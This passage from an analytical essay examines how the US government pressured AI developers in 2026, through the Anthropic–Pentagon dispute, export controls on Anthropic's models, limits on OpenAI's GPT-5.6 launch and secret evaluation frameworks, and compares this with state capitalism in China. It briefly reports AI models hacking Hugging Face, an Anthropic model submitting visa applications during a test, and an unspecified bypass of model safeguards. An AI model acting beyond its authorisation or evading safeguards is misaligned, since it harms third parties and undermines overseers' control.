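One president's restraint is worth less than a law, though, because Trump cannot stop a later Congress from regulating. The text itself also leaves room for turning the four steps into law. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that within days of the ceremony, industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. The companies did not get protection from lawsuits either. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

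Five weeks before the midterm elections, the government gained an answer to voters' fears about AI without having to write or enforce any rules. It also gained promises it could build on.

It began building on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the first deadlines, which the president's AI task force announced after meeting the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date without a completed audit.

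The Accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and Trump called it only "morally binding". But the government can punish a company for breaking its promise in other ways, because it is also a customer and a regulator. When the task force told developers to report incidents in October, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) said the task force took this first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test.

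If a penalty isn't written down, a company cannot estimate *p*, so it may comply more carefully than it would under a fixed fine, or decide that officials are bluffing. The vagueness also lets officials be more lenient with companies they like.

The Accord would fit two rows of Singh and Reuel's framework, since the companies strengthened the state by accepting oversight and the state strengthened them by keeping that oversight light. Whether it was also a partnership depends on how harmful refusing would have been. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign and have suffered no visible harm, which suggests that companies could refuse without serious harm, although Trump may never have asked these two to sign.

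Anthropic had more to fear. It signed four days after losing a case against the Pentagon in a federal appeals court. Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the task force, is the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying the measures against the company. Still, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long called for more caution about AI and may have signed gladly, so the signature alone is not enough to tell whether the company acted out of fear.

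### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The dispute with the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War) is a harder case because Anthropic did refuse. The fullest public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

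Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on lethal weapons that operate without human control. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was not much of a limit.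 He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

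The two threats rest on opposite claims. The label implies that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act implies that it was too important to lose. They can still work together as bargaining tactics, because the label would make it expensive for the company to refuse and the Act would let the government compel it to comply.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. He made a formal risk determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

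### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in a preliminary decision on 26 March and in a final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risks allows.

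Lin's main evidence was the government's own behaviour. The government justified its three measures only with a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of them had been taken. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Right after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and said the two sides were "very close". Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

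The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April, three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

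On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. Katsas was concerned about how the company might design a model before delivery, an opportunity it has with every new version. But the judges do disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a fear of sabotage. Lin saw no specific reason to expect it, while the majority in Washington left more of that judgement to the Pentagon.

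On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin has ruled the wider bans unlawful.

The rulings show another gap in Singh and Reuel's framework, which treats "the state" as a single actor. In August one court strengthened a company's position against the president, and in September another court did the opposite.

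### Who should set the terms

Anthropic's supporters argue that any supplier has the right to decide what it sells and on what conditions, and that a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. The argument is stronger when the supplier knows the product's faults better than the customer does. A manufacturer that says its brakes aren't safe above a certain speed isn't taking control of how the customer drives. Anthropic also publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

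The opposing argument is that the elected government, not Amodei, should decide how the armed forces act. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." The objection carries more weight when only a few companies can make the best models, because their terms of use start to work like national policy. Somebody also has to decide during an operation what counts as "mass" surveillance, and officers may not want to wait for a supplier's lawyers.

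Thayer's word "veto" overstates Anthropic's power, since the company could neither see nor stop a prohibited use. It could only complain afterwards or end the contract. But a limit based on "lawful uses" may restrain the executive branch very little, because the executive usually interprets the law on surveillance and weapons for itself, often in secret.

Both sides accept that Anthropic could decline the work and that the Pentagon could stop buying. If the Pentagon really distrusts Claude, excluding the model from contractors' Pentagon work is a plausible extension of its freedom to stop buying. But the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out, and it used a rarely invoked security law instead. The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to defend on democratic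 grounds, because a company is hardly free to decline the government's business if declining means losing its other customers too.

### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the direct loss was small. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 1% of the $30 billion Anthropic had promised to spend on computing from Microsoft.

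Indirect losses could have been much larger. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though these estimates are probably high because the company was seeking emergency help. The greatest danger may have been to its supply of computing. Its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had followed Hegseth's ban strictly, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which could not have trained or run its models without them.

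In the notation above, the narrower exclusion left *c* − *p* well above *m*, but the full ban might have pushed it below. Anthropic could sustain its refusal partly because a judge intervened within a month. Its independence from the executive therefore depended on the courts, which would be a poor safeguard in a country where courts do not rule against the executive.

Allies helped too. Kennecott had recruited foreign creditors to defend its position in Chile, while Anthropic found its supporters at home. Retired military officers, technology trade associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges backed Anthropic in the Washington case. AFPI says it filed the only outside brief for the government.

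Whether Anthropic kept its leverage depends on what it was trying to achieve. It kept the two restrictions on its own models, but doing so lost it the Pentagon as a customer. It did not get the Pentagon to accept the restrictions, and it has no say over what the Pentagon does with other companies' models. The Pentagon's position was also weaker than Hegseth implied. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Huamani's report suggests that the removal was still going on more than three weeks after that period ended on 2 September.

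This outcome resembles the last row of the threat table, where both sides end up with less than a deal would have given them. This may be because each side was also thinking of other audiences. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If the example persuades other developers to accept "all lawful uses", the Pentagon may recover what it lost on Claude. Anthropic's researchers and customers would have noticed if it had given up the limits, and it told the court that doing so would erode its founding purpose.

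Anthropic has since developed new models that it can bargain with, as Kobrin would have expected. In August, while the Pentagon was still defending the ban, the government and Anthropic were discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, in a range of sensitive settings. If the Pentagon wants a later version for itself, it will have to negotiate over the same two restrictions again.

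## When the home government uses a company as its instrument

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic for half a year without getting it to drop its two restrictions. By contrast, when the Commerce Department sent a letter on 12 June 2026 telling Anthropic to keep foreigners off its two most advanced models, the company switched off both models for everyone the same day.

Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much this kind of power lets a government do. A government may be able to stop a company from selling abroad but unable to make it do anything useful there.

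### Where a government's hold on its companies comes from

The political scientist Robert Gilpin thought American multinationals served their government without needing many orders. In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), he argued that they had spread after 1945 because American military and financial power kept other countries open to them. In return, Washington got foreign earnings, access to raw materials and allies tied into an American-led economy. This arrangement works only if the home state is dominant and its interests mostly overlap with those of its companies. Gilpin doubted it would last, because companies that invest abroad take capital and technology with them, which strengthens their home state's future rivals.

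Overlapping interests make Gilpin's claim hard to test, because a company that does what the government wants may only be pursuing its own interests. Stephen Krasner therefore looked for cases where the two disagreed. In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), he studied American policy on foreign raw materials and judged a state's strength by whether it could resist pressure from companies, change what companies do, and change the structure of an industry. He found that American leaders could often resist pressure but had trouble with the other two.

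Two oil cases show how a home government can struggle to use companies as its instruments. In 1943 the Roosevelt administration set up a corporation to buy the Saudi oil concession from the two American companies that held it. The companies resisted and the plan collapsed. After the 1953 coup in Iran, the Eisenhower administration wanted American companies to join a consortium that would get Iranian oil flowing again. The companies had plenty of oil elsewhere and joined only after the government assured them that it would not treat the consortium as a breach of antitrust law.

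William Norris developed a more detailed account with China in mind. In *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016), he compares the state to an employer who cannot watch an employee all day. Its control over a company depends on five things:

1. whether their goals are compatible
2. the structure of the market, including how many companies the state has to deal with
3. whether the state itself is united
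4. how directly the company reports to the state
5. which side has more resources, such as staff and expertise

Norris also separates control from coincidence. A company's foreign deals may help its home state's security without anyone in government having planned them.

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) is about networks more than companies. Money and data tend to flow through a few hubs, which companies usually built for commercial reasons. A state can use a hub to watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off (the chokepoint effect). To do so, it needs a network with few hubs, legal authority over them, and domestic laws and institutions that let officials use that authority. Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' payment messages. SWIFT's managers did not want a political role, but it disconnected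 Iranian banks in 2012 when the European Union, under American pressure, required it to.

| Theory | What gives the state its hold | Must the company share the state's goals? | What weakens the hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilpin | Military and financial dominance | Mostly | Investment abroad builds up rivals |
| Krasner | Leaders who can resist and redirect companies | No, but the state may have to pay if they differ | Few means of changing companies' behaviour |
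| Norris | The five conditions above | It helps a great deal | Divided officials and poor supervision |
| Farrell and Newman | Legal authority over a hub | No | Other countries find a way round the hub |

Norris's theory conflicts most directly with Farrell and Newman's. Norris reasons that a company with its own aims and better information than its supervisors should be hard to control. For Farrell and Newman, neither the company's aims nor its information matters much if officials can lawfully close the hub. Both theories may be right, because closing a hub is a different task from getting a company to work for the government.

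### Stopping a company and steering it

A government that vetoes one of a company's options leaves it free to choose among the rest, whereas a government that directs a company decides what it will do. A veto is much easier to enforce. Officials can see within minutes whether a model is still available abroad, but if they order a developer to build an excellent Arabic-language model for an ally, they can't easily tell whether it has assigned its best engineers to it.

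The definition of an instrument used so far covers both a company that its government directs to act abroad and one that its government forbids from doing so. The veto is the weaker form, because a company that stays at home under orders does not carry out a policy abroad in the way that a company building a port for its government does.

A government can direct a company through a veto if the veto leaves the company only one tolerable option. Suppose a developer earns 100 from selling a model worldwide, 20 from selling it only to Americans after paying to check their nationality, and nothing from withdrawing it. If the government bans foreign sales, the developer sells only to Americans. Now suppose reliable checks would take months and one mistake could mean prosecution, so that the American-only option is worth −10. The same ban now makes the developer withdraw the model entirely. If officials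 wanted the model withdrawn, they have directed the company without ordering the withdrawal.

### The voluntary order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

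Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI until March, dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. The shorter period was a concession to the industry. But Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end with release to trusted partners, not necessarily to the public. Nothing in the order limits how long the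 partners' "early" access may last.

The same article borrows Farrell and Newman's idea of a chokepoint but adds a reason for companies to welcome one. The leading developers help write the rules and choose who gets early access, which may keep smaller competitors behind. On this reading, they are closer to partners than instruments, at least while they expect to influence the officials in charge. OpenAI's reaction is consistent with this reading, since Altman endorsed the order and the company planned to press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

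The voluntary design also had a weakness for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order contained no penalty for declining, but officials found one elsewhere.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the public model, Fable 5, or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald.

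Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. Officials had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but had described it only verbally. Anthropic said the method was narrow, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. The company complied but objected that this standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

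The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. That regulation mainly concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters, and Just Security reports that the department has used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

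It isn't clear that the law extends this far. Foreign users sent prompts to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, but the company had not sent its model weights abroad. Whether that kind of access is an export is unsettled, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. Specialists told the Miami Herald that the regulations do not control remote access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The Act provides for an interagency process to identify emerging technologies, so his claim that no review was needed is open to dispute.

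Anthropic did not take the question to court. The Act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, so the company would have had a harder case than it had against the Pentagon. A ban on its best product also costs more per week of litigation than losing one customer. In the earlier notation, *p* was large and the courts could do little to reduce it quickly.

The directive also affected Americans, because Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of sorting its users by nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this outcome and knew that a ban on foreigners would produce it. Its best evidence is an Axios report that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The same report quotes an official who wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its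 systems. But that would also fit a ban meant only for foreigners, since the hackers officials fear most are foreign. If Transformer is right, the veto worked as direction, and Anthropic faced roughly the −10 in the example.

### How the models came back

The government loosened the ban in stages. A second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organizations, about 100 according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a passage recording Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American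 interests.

Neither side has explained what Anthropic's commitment on releases requires. According to a letter from Lutnick cited by DW, the company also agreed to look for security problems and address them proactively. A general promise to do that would add little to what Anthropic already did, but a promise to clear future releases with officials would be much more valuable to the government than the ban, because it would still apply after the ban ended.

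Norris's five conditions would have led an analyst to expect a weaker government:

- **Goals.** Anthropic wanted to sell the models, though it agreed that a government should be able to block dangerous ones.
- **Market structure.** Only a few American developers can make such models, so officials can keep track of them but cannot easily replace one.
- **Unity.** Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Department, which issued the letter, had only a consultative role under the June order.
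- **Reporting.** No official sat inside Anthropic. The government apparently learned of the bypass from Amazon, one of the company's investors.
- **Resources.** The Brennan Center reports that the civilian cybersecurity agency, one of three agencies setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff.

Yet the ban took effect in a day, which Farrell and Newman explain better. Anthropic's own servers and a few cloud companies handled all use of the models, so there was a hub, and an American department claimed authority over it. Farrell and Newman's third condition, suitable law, looks doubtful here, but a doubtful law is enough if the company does not dare to challenge it. Norris's conditions may explain what the government did not get. Officials could not say what would make such a model safe to release and needed Anthropic's engineers to work that out.

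The home government could also use the hub to gather intelligence, which is the panopticon effect. Anthropic had begun to require 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Those records would interest an intelligence agency, though there is no public sign that any agency has asked for them.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of partners

The same government asked OpenAI to limit a launch, but without a letter. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it launched the model only for a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news". The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default (RANE, 2026), and explained that a short-term limit was the strongest path to a wider release (The National, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch.

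Altman's statement about the original plan shows what OpenAI would have done if left alone, which makes this case easier to classify than most. How freely the company agreed is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which is a likely inference about motive. OpenAI may also have valued good relations for their own sake, since a delay of less than two weeks was a small concession.

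Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which might mean only that it handed over a list. RANE says the government vetted the partners. The difference matters because a company loses control over who its customers are if it needs government approval for them, rather than just having to report them.

The question came up again in July with Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) describes a system in which agencies and companies find flaws, verify them and release fixes quickly. Its announcement contains nothing about approving who may use a model. But a CNBC report of 17 July, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites a person familiar with the matter who said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge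 of those approvals. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their cybersecurity models themselves, through their Project Glasswing and Daybreak programmes.

A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The June order suggests one way to reconcile the two accounts. It created the clearinghouse in one section and provided for joint selection of trusted partners in another, so CNBC's source may have attributed a real plan to the wrong programme. Even then, it would be unclear how much say the companies keep, because "collaborate" could mean that they are only consulted or that they can veto the government's choices.

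### Is this a licensing system?

The framework was due in early August. According to Fortune (2026), officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish it, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details.

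The public therefore does not know which models the framework covers, where the threshold lies or who the trusted partners are. The government has some reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold, and an attacker could learn what the NSA worries about. The case for keeping the procedure and the partner criteria secret seems weaker. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies' uncertainty about a partner programme that many of them want to join.

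Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that nobody knows whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This is already a practical concern, because in September the US government asked developers to hold new models back from British testers.

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the whole arrangement licensing in practice. He says the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, though Congress never gave it that power. His think tank is a liberal critic of Trump, but people on the right make the same argument. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the free-market Foundation for American Innovation, described the June order as an involuntary licensing regime and said that even the administration did not know what a developer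 would have to do to qualify.

The administration can accurately say that section 3(c) is still in force and that the framework does not require developers to submit models. But in June Anthropic released a model that officials had asked it to hold back, and within days the company needed a licence to let foreigners use it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses. A developer deciding whether to decline a review has to take that risk into account.

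"Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure, but it makes the procedure sound better than it is. Developers have to guess what officials want, without the published criteria, written decisions and appeals that applicants for an ordinary licence get. This uncertainty may make them more obedient than published rules would. Smaller developers are worse off than large ones because they have fewer officials to ask.

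One episode is weak evidence of how the government would treat the next refusal. Officials might have backed down if OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 as planned, particularly after Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 17 July with results close to the best American models'. Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." A chokepoint on American models gives the government less leverage when foreigners can get a close substitute from China.

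### Selling American AI to allies

So far the government had mostly stopped or delayed things. Evidence that a company carries out foreign policy should include something it does abroad because its government wants it done. The American AI exports programme, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to produce such activity. It bundles infrastructure, software and models into complete systems for allied countries, so that they build on American technology instead of Chinese.

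The government offers rewards to get companies to take part. Axios lists faster reviews of export licences, priority for federal credit, diplomatic help with foreign governments and a coordinated point of contact among agencies. A company that ignores the programme loses these benefits but can keep selling as before. Because companies are free to refuse, those that take part are partners by the definition used here, even when they sell what Washington wants sold. Eisenhower's officials got the oil companies into Iran in much the same way.

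Even this may overstate the government's influence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The government would then be paying for exports it was going to get free. They want officials to treat the programme as economic statecraft and support sales that serve a strategic purpose and would not happen otherwise. A data centre in a rich Gulf state probably fails that test, while one in a poorer country where a Chinese supplier is about to win the contract might pass, but the company would want a larger reward for building it.

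Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but the government has not used it to make any developer supply a model. This is consistent with Krasner's view of the American state, in which officials can easily forbid things but usually have to persuade or pay when they want something done.

Using the veto also makes the export programme harder to run. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the sudden removal of America's best models from foreign use showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. Suppose an American system is worth 10 a year more to a foreign ministry than a weaker model it could run itself, but the ministry would lose 40 in any year when Washington cut it off. If *q* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, the American system is the better choice only if:

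10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* > 0, which means *q* < 20%

Before June 2026, few buyers would have put *q* near 20%. Afterwards, a cautious buyer might, and the exporter would have to compensate with a discount or a promise from the US government.

Washington might accept that drawback if restricted access also gave it influence over allies. Axios calls models and chips new instruments of American influence, and Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit in June. While the restrictions were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. But they had their own reasons to want secure mineral supplies, and no public document shows that the United States offered them Anthropic's models in exchange for joining. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* instead presents Anthropic as a public example of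 what the US government can do to a company.

Some foreign customers are already planning for the next cut-off. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that would gain from such plans, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and build around it where they could not. France tried to build around it in 1966, launching a national computer industry after the US government refused to license powerful American computers for the French nuclear weapons programme. France tested a hydrogen bomb two years later, but its computer company struggled. In the mid-1970s the French government let the company merge with one partly owned by the American firm Honeywell.

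## State capitalism and government claims on AI companies

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its best models, although the department owned no shares in the company. Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its equity. If officials can get a company to withdraw its models by sending a letter, it isn't obvious what they would gain by owning a small part of it. Political economists study government ownership as part of state capitalism, a term they have mostly used for China and other emerging economies.

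### Owners, part-owners and lenders

In state capitalism, the state steers firms through ownership, finance, or party and administrative influence. *Leviathan in Business* (Musacchio and Lazzarini 2012) defines state capitalism by the government's majority or minority shareholdings in companies and by the subsidized credit or other privileges granted to private firms.

A government that owns most of a company's shares usually controls it by appointing the directors and managers, as Brazil does at the oil company Petrobras. The privatizations of the 1980s and 1990s left many governments with minority stakes instead, held directly or through development banks, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. By 2005, more than half of the German federal government's company holdings were minority stakes. *Reinventing state capitalism* (Musacchio and Lazzarini, 2014) also describes governments as financial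 backers of purely private firms. A state bank can lend on condition that the borrower does what the government wants.

Several minority stakes can together give a state control of a company. In 1997 Brazil sold control of the mining company Vale to a group that included private investors, the state development bank and the pension funds of state-owned companies. None of the public investors had a majority, but together they held more than half of the controlling shares. In 2009 President Lula publicly pressed Vale to invest in Brazilian steel mills and buy Brazilian ships. The private shareholders eventually gave in, and in April 2011 the board dismissed the chief executive, Roger Agnelli.

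The results for companies vary. Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio found in *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* that the Brazilian development bank's minority stakes raised firms' returns. India's government has directed the state-controlled Life Insurance Corporation to buy shares in partial privatizations. Musacchio and Lazzarini report that a group of those investments had lost 24% by April 2012.

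A common economic argument for public investment is that private investors won't supply enough money for large, slow projects. This argument fits Chinese AI much better than American AI, which has no shortage of private investors. The US government would need a different reason to take shares in OpenAI, such as giving the public part of the profits.

### Political control of private firms

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022) that since the 2008 financial crisis China has moved beyond ordinary state capitalism to a model they call party-state capitalism. The Communist Party still owns companies and directs credit, but it now puts political control and risk management ahead of fast growth, and extends that control to firms it does not own.

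China's party-state influences private companies partly from inside them. By 2018, 73% of non-state companies had party cells, groups of party members within the workplace. State investment companies also buy small stakes, generally below 3%, in listed private firms in strategic industries. During the stock market crisis of 2015, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion renminbi of shares and ended up holding shares in half of all listed companies. Some stakes carry unusual powers. In 2016 the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, took 1% of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto content.

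The party also expects loyalty from business leaders. In late 2020, regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing days before it was due, after its founder Jack Ma criticized them in a speech. A court sentenced the property developer Ren Zhiqiang to 18 years in prison for corruption after he called Xi Jinping a clown. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization, no matter who owns it, to support the state's intelligence work.

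Pearson and colleagues limit their claim mainly to large companies in strategic industries or with technology that has military uses. Small firms that sell domestically face much less of this pressure. A frontier AI developer may have only a few hundred employees, but it clearly belongs with the strategic companies.

Because of this control, foreign governments can't easily distinguish a company from the party, so they restrict Chinese firms even when the firms have done nothing wrong. Pearson and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to make itself safer make other states feel less safe. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of its becoming famous in January 2025. The company couldn't prove it would refuse a request from Chinese intelligence, because refusing is illegal under Chinese law.

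### Is state capitalism a type of country?

The political economists Ilias Alami and Adam Dixon doubt that the term "state capitalism" describes a distinct group of countries. *State capitalisms redux* (2020), their literature review, identifies three problems with it. Writers who use the term often lack a theory of the state's role under capitalism in general, and they disagree about when state capitalism began and where it exists. Those who define it as any active state must include nearly every country, while others who limit it to China and Russia must explain why they exclude countries with similar policies.

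ProMarket notes that Brazil, India and Norway share some features people associate with Chinese state capitalism, though the term sounds more ominous when applied to autocracies. Musacchio and Lazzarini's definition is similarly broad, because "other privileges" could cover an American defence contract or a tax break for a data centre.

Alami and Dixon want to keep the term "state capitalism". In *Uneven and combined state capitalism*, they use it to study how states around the world are expanding their role as promoters, supervisors and owners of capital. Alami has since applied this approach to Donald Trump's second term. LPE Project's *State capitalist mutations under Trump 2.0* warns against dismissing recent American policy as what states always do, since something new may be happening.

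Their objection is sound, and it suggests comparing particular claims on particular companies instead of sorting countries into two categories. But the comparison should include what happens to people who refuse. Anthropic's chief executive turned down the Pentagon's terms and his company sued, while no head of a Chinese developer has publicly tried anything similar.

### What Chinese developers get and give

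Chinese developers can get money from both the central government and cities. The central government set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund in January 2025. In March 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, raised about 1.8 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, three cities that were competing to attract AI firms. Zhipu also had private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

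State-backed investors hold special shares in some of the larger developers. One bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and received one of its three board seats. Another took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. ByteDance and Alibaba both train large models, but the stakes were in businesses that handle news and video. The stakes show that the government cares about content, but they show much less about how it might influence model training.

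The Chinese government can control what a model tells the public through regulation, without holding a special share in the developer. Rules from 2023 require developers to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering many public services, and the models' output must reflect "core socialist values". The same rules apply to state-backed Zhipu and to companies with no state money.

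Chinese officials also influence which chips the companies buy. In August 2025 they discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. The next month, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. In January 2026, according to Reuters, China allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips and gave DeepSeek conditional approval.

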